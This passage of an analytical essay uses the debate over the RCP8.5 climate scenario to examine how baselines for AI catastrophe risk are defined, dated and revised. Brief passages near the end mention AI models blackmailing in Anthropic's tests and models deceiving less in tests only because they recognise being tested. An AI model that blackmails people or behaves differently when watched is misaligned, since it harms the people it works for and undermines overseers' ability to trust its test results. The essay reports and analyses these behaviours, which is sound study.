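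*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes the world behind the highest pathway. Its population reaches 12 billion by 2100, but average income is only about $20,000 a year in 2005 dollars. Clean technology improves slowly, so people meet most of their growing demand for energy with fossil fuels, and coal use rises almost tenfold. The energy needed to produce a dollar of output falls by 0.5% a year, compared with an average of about 1% between 1940 and 2000. After a century, a dollar of output would take 61% as much energy as at the start at the slower rate, and 37% at the faster one.

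Riahi and colleagues left climate policy out of the scenario but included existing and planned laws on air pollution, some of which affect how power stations burn coal. They also assumed that these rules would get stricter as people became richer. Defining "no climate policy" therefore required a decision about which other policies to include, and defining "no safety effort" requires the same kind of decision, for example about whether training a model to follow instructions counts as safety effort.

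### How the label spread

The label goes back to the original paper, in which Riahi and colleagues call RCP8.5 "a relatively conservative business as usual case". That wording complicates the case made by Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at Berkeley Earth and one of the label's main critics. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was "a reasonable criticism" that people had too often interpreted RCP8.5 as business as usual. The newspaper added that it was never intended to be. But Riahi and colleagues wrote "a" business-as-usual case, not "the", and placed it at the upper end of the range. Bostrom's "a plausible default outcome" and MIRI's "the default outcome" differ in much the same way.

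*The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) reports that a sizeable share of recent climate impact studies used RCP8.5, and that people frequently called it business as usual. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) attributes this partly to poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. The design of the set of scenarios may also have contributed. RCP6 could represent either a medium baseline or a world with some climate policy, while RCP8.5 could only be a baseline, so a scientist comparing worlds with and without climate policy would naturally have picked RCP8.5 for the one without.

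Van Vuuren and colleagues had warned against such comparisons. The four pathways came from four different models, with different assumptions about population and technology. The gap between two of them therefore doesn't measure the effect of policy, just as comparing patients who chose surgery with patients who refused it doesn't measure the effect of surgery. To estimate the effect of policy, Riahi and colleagues kept RCP8.5's population and economy and added emissions limits tight enough to bring the forcing down to 6, 4.5 or 2.6.

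"Business as usual" could also mean either a world with no climate policy or one in which existing policies continue. The first corresponds to the no-safety-effort reading of "default" and the second to the business-as-usual reading. As governments adopted climate policies, these two scenarios grew more different, but people kept using the same name for both.

### Whether the world was following RCP8.5

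In January 2020 Hausfather and Glen Peters published a comment in *Nature* urging people to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They argued that RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year, as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off.

Some climate scientists were unimpressed. Gavin Schmidt, writing on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2020), was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but thought the change was "just not very substantive". The last report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had already suggested dropping it. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, pointed out that a *Wall Street Journal* article dismissing the need for rapid cuts in emissions had relied heavily on an earlier piece by Hausfather.

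That August, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the scenario in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. Total human emissions of carbon dioxide since 2005 were within 1% of the total in RCP8.5, a closer match than with any other RCP. According to a summary by TABLE, a platform for debates about food systems, they also considered RCP8.5 a good match up to 2050 under both "business as usual" and "business as intended". The first included only policies already in place, while the second added policies that governments had announced but not yet carried out. In ICCI's more qualified account of the same paper, *Emissions To-date Consistent with Worst-Case Scenario for Global Warming*, human emissions between 2030 and 2050 fall somewhere between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5, and thawing permafrost and other missing feedbacks are expected to bring the total closer to RCP8.5.

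Hausfather and Peters replied that RCP4.5 or RCP6 fitted better if one counted only fossil fuel emissions. They also made the same comparison with a newer generation of scenarios and found that two of the middle ones matched near-term emissions much better than the highest one. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, defended using total emissions, which also include those from clearing forests and other changes in land use.

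Both sides could be right about their own totals, but a match through 2020 or even 2050 is weak evidence about 2100. All four RCPs start from roughly the same emissions, and a running total changes slowly. If emissions stay flat in one scenario and grow by 1% a year in another, the two totals differ by only 7% after 15 years, but by 66% after 95 years. This is also why Schwalm and colleagues found that pandemic restrictions lasting to the end of 2020 would change the total since 2005 by less than 1%. Some of RCP8.5's most doubtful assumptions, such as turning coal into fuel for vehicles once oil runs short, are about the later part of the century. The data gave Schwalm and colleagues a reasonable case for using RCP8.5 to plan for the next few decades, but didn't show that RCP8.5 was where the world would be in 2100 without new policies.

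The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, published in stages from 2021, concluded that the highest-emissions scenarios had become considerably less likely but could not be ruled out.

### The scenarios of 2026

Van Vuuren and a large group of co-authors published the framework for the next round of climate simulations in April 2026. The framework has no successor to RCP8.5. They write, in a sentence that Hausfather and colleagues quote, that such high emissions "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions.

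A new scenario called Medium roughly follows current policies. Another, called High, assumes governments undo the past decade's climate policies and clean energy improves more slowly. The new set drops the old best case as well as the worst. According to IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the modellers' own consortium, even the lowest scenario no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C. In E&E News' *The worst-case climate scenario is gone*, Van Vuuren said the best pathway his team could think of peaks at about 1.7 or 1.8°C of warming before falling.

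Politicians had taken up the dispute before then. In May 2025 President Donald Trump's executive order on "gold standard science" criticized federal agencies for using RCP8.5. A year later he wrote "good riddance" to the scenario on social media and claimed that the UN's top climate committee had just admitted it was wrong. *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) calls that claim false. The IPCC had asked for new scenarios in the 2000s but left their development to researchers, who had said from the start that the scenarios weren't forecasts. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, called the story "bad faith", since researchers write new scenarios for every round of simulations.

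Others saw the end of RCP8.5 as a success. The European Commission's *5 things you should know about climate scenarios* (2026) attributes it to "real progress in global climate action". *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* (King, 2026) also credits climate action. The newsletter post *How different are RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 climate change impacts?* is more critical. It accepts that scientists were right to update their scenarios but says they took too long. It also dismisses as "revisionist history" the idea that climate policy is the main reason RCP8.5 is implausible.

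### How much warming people avoided

These disagreements are partly about what would have happened otherwise. Hausfather and colleagues estimate this by comparing average warming by 2100 in several scenarios. The RCP8.5 figure below is their figure for the Medium scenario plus the gap they report between the two.

| Scenario | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | About 4.5°C |
| Average of published baseline scenarios | About 3.5°C |
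| New High scenario | About 3.3°C |
| New Medium scenario | About 2.8°C |

The gap between RCP8.5 and Medium is about 1.7°C. If the world had been heading for RCP8.5, policy and technology would have prevented all of that warming. Hausfather and colleagues think the average baseline is a much better guess at where the world was heading. On that baseline, people have avoided about 0.7°C, or 41% of the gap, and the other 1°C was never likely.

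The split depends heavily on the guessed baseline. If the world had been heading for 4°C, people would have avoided 1.2°C, or 71% of the gap. If it had been heading for 3°C, they would have avoided only 0.2°C. Hausfather and colleagues call the true baseline unknowable, and say their own estimate may be slightly too low because some of the baseline scenarios were written after clean energy had become cheaper. As a check, they cite the research group Climate Action Tracker, whose projection under existing policies fell from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026.

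Climate policy doesn't account for all of the 0.7°C either. Clean energy would probably have become cheaper even without the Paris Agreement of 2015, though governments contributed to that too. Solar power is cheap because of American research in the 1950s and 1970s, German and Japanese subsidies in the 1990s, and enormous Chinese investment more recently. Anyone estimating what would have happened without climate policy has to decide how much of this to count as climate policy.

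### Lowering a risk and finding that it was lower

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk about how the risks in his 2020 book have changed, Toby Ord discusses emissions and climate sensitivity separately. Climate sensitivity is roughly how much the planet would warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled from its pre-industrial level. Without feedbacks, the warming would be about 1.2°C, but changes in clouds and water vapour make it higher and much harder to estimate.

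When Ord wrote the book, the IPCC thought there was a two-thirds chance that climate sensitivity was between 1.5 and 4.5°C, which left about a 1 in 6 chance that it was higher. Much of the existential risk came from that possibility. The IPCC has since narrowed the range, which had hardly changed in 40 years, to between 2.5 and 4°C, and thinks sensitivity is 95% likely to be below 5°C. Researchers had learned that high sensitivity was less likely than they had feared, but the sensitivity itself hadn't changed. By contrast, Ord says that people's actions brought emissions below what they would have been under business as usual.

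Ord's distinction is sound, but emissions don't fit entirely on one side of it, because some of the fall in expected emissions also came from evidence. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. If it didn't, that future was never possible, whatever governments did. The rapid growth in coal use during the 2000s also proved a poor guide to the longer trend. Much of the 1°C that was never likely could have been discounted without new evidence, because the papers of 2011 had already put RCP8.5 near the top of the baseline range.

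The distinction matters because a risk that people have lowered can go back up if they stop, whereas a government can't undo a discovery about coal reserves or clouds. Under the High scenario, in which governments undo their policies, warming by 2100 is about 0.5°C more than under Medium, so most of the 0.7°C would be lost.

The same question arises when AI looks safer than it did. Blackmail fell in Anthropic's tests after a change in training, so this is mostly a risk that people lowered, and it could return in a model without that training. If Garriga-Alonso is right that ordinary text already teaches models what is good, then part of the danger was never as great as people feared. Someone who sees only the better test results can't tell how much of the apparent improvement comes from people lowering the risk and how much from their having overestimated it.

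Changes that are neither safety work nor discoveries can also move the baseline. Ord notes that the leading AI systems of about 2019 were agents that learned to win games, while their successors learned from vast amounts of human writing and so had far more information about human values. Companies didn't switch to language models for safety, so a no-safety-effort baseline from 2019 would differ from a later one. Companies have since built agents out of language models, as Ord expected they could, so the baseline has probably moved again.

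### Naming, dating and revising an AI baseline

Much of the confusion over RCP8.5 could have been avoided if people had said which policies they were assuming. The distinction between "business as usual" and "business as intended" would be useful for AI too. OpenAI's proposal for industry-wide safety thresholds is business as intended until companies adopt it. Anyone who calls catastrophe the default under present policy should say whether they are counting such promises.

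A baseline also needs a date. In a 2019 Breakthrough Institute article, *A 3C World Is Now "Business as Usual"*, Hausfather and Ritchie argued that policies and commitments then in place would lead to about 3°C of warming, well below the 4 or 5°C in many baselines still in use. Cotra's argument about AI training also needs a date because it concerns the methods of 2022, and Anthropic has since begun to use some of the measures she left out.

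Revising a baseline can hide progress. The new Medium scenario is only 0.2°C below the 2019 baseline of 3°C, but 0.7°C below the average scenario without climate policy. A forecaster needs the newest baseline, but someone checking whether past efforts worked needs the old one. An AI company that compares each model only with the previous one could likewise miss how much its safety training does.

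RCP8.5 was more useful as a stress test than as a forecast. *Looking Up at the Dam*, a chapter by a former British Foreign Office official, argues for studying such extremes. Its first rule of risk assessment is to "find out what is the worst that could happen". In one example, Sir David King, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, assessed the risk of a deadly virus spreading through the country. The probability was below 1%, but so many people might have died that the government acted quickly. The assessment's usefulness didn't depend on the outbreak happening, and King would have made it less useful by calling the outbreak the default outcome.

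Stress tests that simulate a very hot world are still relevant, even though the emissions they assume are not. The climate may turn out to be more sensitive than expected, so even the Medium scenario has about a 2% chance of 4°C or more of warming by 2100.

Engineers could use the unguided optimizer as a stress test for AI without expecting anyone to build one. A safeguard that would contain a brilliant system with harmful goals would presumably contain a less dangerous one too. But if engineers call the optimizer's behaviour "the default outcome", many people will take that as a forecast. When a later generation of systems behaves differently, critics can say the forecast failed, as Trump did with RCP8.5.

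### Where the comparison fails

Climate researchers can check their scenarios against measurements every year. Emissions are a reasonable guide to which scenario the world is following, because Van Vuuren and colleagues found that radiative forcing in 2100 is closely related to total carbon dioxide emissions over the century. Even so, Schwalm and colleagues disagreed with Hausfather and Peters about which emissions to count.

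There is no equivalent agreed quantity for AI catastrophe. Researchers can measure how often a model deceives people in tests, how long a task it can complete, or how many serious incidents companies report. Nobody knows how to convert any of these into a probability of catastrophe. For some of them, it isn't even clear whether a change means more risk or less, since a model may deceive less in tests only because it recognizes that it is being tested.

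Climate researchers also had many published baseline scenarios to average, and a physical theory that connects emissions to warming. Their average may be wrong, but it gave Hausfather and colleagues a reason to prefer 3.5°C to 4.5°C. Writers on AI have a few detailed stories and some personal estimates, so if someone calls MIRI's prediction the AI equivalent of RCP8.5, nobody can look up whether it is near the 90th percentile or the middle of the range.

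The two cases also differ in how evidence arrives. RCP8.5 became less plausible over about 15 years, while the planet warmed gradually and people could watch coal use level off. Yudkowsky and Soares expect no such gradual warning from AI, so 15 years without a disaster would be only slight evidence against their theory, though it would be strong evidence against a theory of steadily growing harm.

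So the finding that RCP8.5 was too high is not evidence that predictions of AI catastrophe are exaggerated. Researchers reached it by studying coal reserves, energy prices and emissions, which have no bearing on whether a superintelligence would be aligned. The revision that removed RCP8.5 also removed the most hopeful scenario, because emissions hadn't fallen fast enough.
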